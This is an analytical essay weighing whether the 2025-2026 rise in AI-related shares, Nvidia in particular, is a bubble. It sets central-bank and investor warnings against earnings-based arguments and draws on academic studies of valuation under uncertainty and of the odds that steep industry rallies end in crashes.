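In December 2025 the Bank of England warned of a possible "sharp correction" in technology shares and compared American valuations with those before the dot-com collapse, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November 2026 that there were risks if markets overvalued the returns on AI or if profits came late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, compared Nvidia to Cisco in the dot-com boom in November 2025.

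Burry accepts that AI companies are profitable. The companies whose shares did most to lift the market in the late 1990s were also profitable, and their shareholders lost heavily because an investment boom outran demand. On this view, investors in 2026 may be wrong about profits more than about multiples. Nvidia's profit comes from its customers' capital spending. Those customers have so far recorded only a small part of that spending as a cost, because they depreciate it over several years, so for a while both sides report high profits. If spending slows, Nvidia's profit drops at once while its customers' depreciation keeps rising.

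Strong results in late 2026 don't refute this. S&P 500 profits rose 9 percent in 2000 while the index fell 10 percent, and profits slumped the next year.

### The case for prices backed by profits

Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the AI boom differed from the dot-com one because the highly valued companies had real earnings. Yardeni has held to this view through the fall, calling the market an "earnings-led bull market" in November in *US MARKETS CALL* (2026) and writing on 5 December that the bull market remained intact. Lee (2026), in *2027 OUTLOOK (Lee): The case for P/E expansion*, expects the P/E multiple to rise and the S&P 500 to reach 8,900 by the end of 2027.

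The best evidence against a bubble is that rising profit forecasts drove the market's gains. From the start of 2026 to 21 October, the S&P 500 rose 13.3 percent, expected profits rose 31 percent, and the forward price-to-earnings ratio fell 13.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). In a bubble, investors normally pay more and more for each dollar of expected profit, but here they paid less. Profits were also growing outside the AI industry. FactSet reported around the start of November that the "Magnificent 7" were increasing profits more slowly than the other 493 members of the index, although Nvidia had not yet published its results.

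### How the fall since October bears on each

Those who saw a bubble had predicted a large drop in AI shares, and Nvidia and Oracle have had one, but those who trust profits can answer that profits kept rising, so the shares are now cheaper relative to profits than before. Ro senses reluctance in many strategists' forecasts for 2027 and suggests this is because profit forecasts point to a better outlook while falling multiples point to a worse one.

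The fall in share prices is stronger evidence against the simple version of the profit argument, that large profits keep a share price from collapsing. Nvidia's profit per share rose 21 percent between its August and November reports, while its share price fell by almost half. Even Yardeni, a committed optimist, lowered his year-end target for the S&P 500 from 8,400 to 7,900 in September and to 7,500 in November.

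The evidence gives less support to the claim of a market-wide bubble. The S&P 500 was 6.7 percent below its record on 4 December, and it started from a forward price-to-earnings ratio of about 19 or 20, not 25. After the fall, the Bank of England still considered shares stretched on some measures and heavily dependent on future AI profits, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Leger shares the concern about the long-run ratio but shows that it has little power to predict returns over one to five years. His model, which relies on that ratio, forecasts returns of 1.3 percent a year over 16 years, which implies a long period of weak returns rather than a crash.

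### Uncertainty as a reason for high prices

In *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2006) answer "not necessarily". They argue that uncertainty about a company's growth raises its value, because growth compounds. If investors know that profit will grow 10 percent a year for ten years, they expect it to end up 2.6 times as large. If they instead think that annual growth over the ten years is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, profit will end up either unchanged or 6.2 times as large, which averages 3.6 times. The expected growth rate is the same in both cases, but expected profit after ten years is 39 percent higher in the second, so the company is worth more.

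More generally, if investors' beliefs about the growth rate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and growth continues for *T* years, the uncertainty multiplies expected profit by

e^(*σ*²*T*²/2)

With ten years of growth, a *σ* of 5 percentage points adds 13 percent to the value, and a *σ* of 10 points adds 65 percent. Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's price at its peak and judged that amount high but plausible. Their model also predicts volatile prices, because news about growth changes expected profits many years ahead, and Nasdaq shares were very volatile.

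The argument implies that a crash does not prove there was a bubble. In the example, if investors learn that growth will be 10 percent, the price falls 28 percent even though average expected growth has not changed.

Nvidia in autumn 2026 doesn't fit the simple model well, because its multiple had dropped sharply even though uncertainty had increased. Options implied a larger move before the November report than before the August one. Uncertainty about a company's accounts, or about whether its customers can pay, offers little of the upside that makes uncertain growth valuable. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), a later paper by the same economists, may fit better. While a new technology is small, investors can spread its risk across other holdings. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return and prices fall even if the technology succeeds.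 The paper's conditions were present in 2026, when the index depended on a few AI companies and the Bank of England was worried about links between lenders. But nobody observes investors' uncertainty directly, so almost any price can be made to fit the theory.

### How often steep rises end in crashes

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tests the argument by Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics, that nobody can identify a bubble before it bursts. It examines every American industry since 1926 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases, the industry's shares then fell by 40 percent or more within two years.

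Fama was right that average returns after these steep rises were not unusually low. The industries that didn't crash often kept rising. But the risk of a crash increased with the size of the rise, from about 20 percent when an industry had gained 50 percentage points more than the market to about 80 percent when it had gained 150 points more. Crashes were also more likely where volatility had increased, where companies were issuing many new shares and where the price rise had accelerated.

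An index of chip companies rose about 42 percent in 2025 and another 61 percent by late August 2026, nearly 130 percent in all, while the S&P 500 rose about 30 percent. That puts chip shares at the study's threshold, where the historical odds of a crash were about even. Volatility has increased since then, and investors expect companies to issue more shares, both of which raise the odds. Nvidia's decline passed the 40 percent mark on 20 November, when its shares were 47 percent below their October record. Single shares fall that far much more often than whole industries, and AMD and Broadcom rose on some of the days when Nvidia fell. The study's two-year window for the chip industry runs until 2028.
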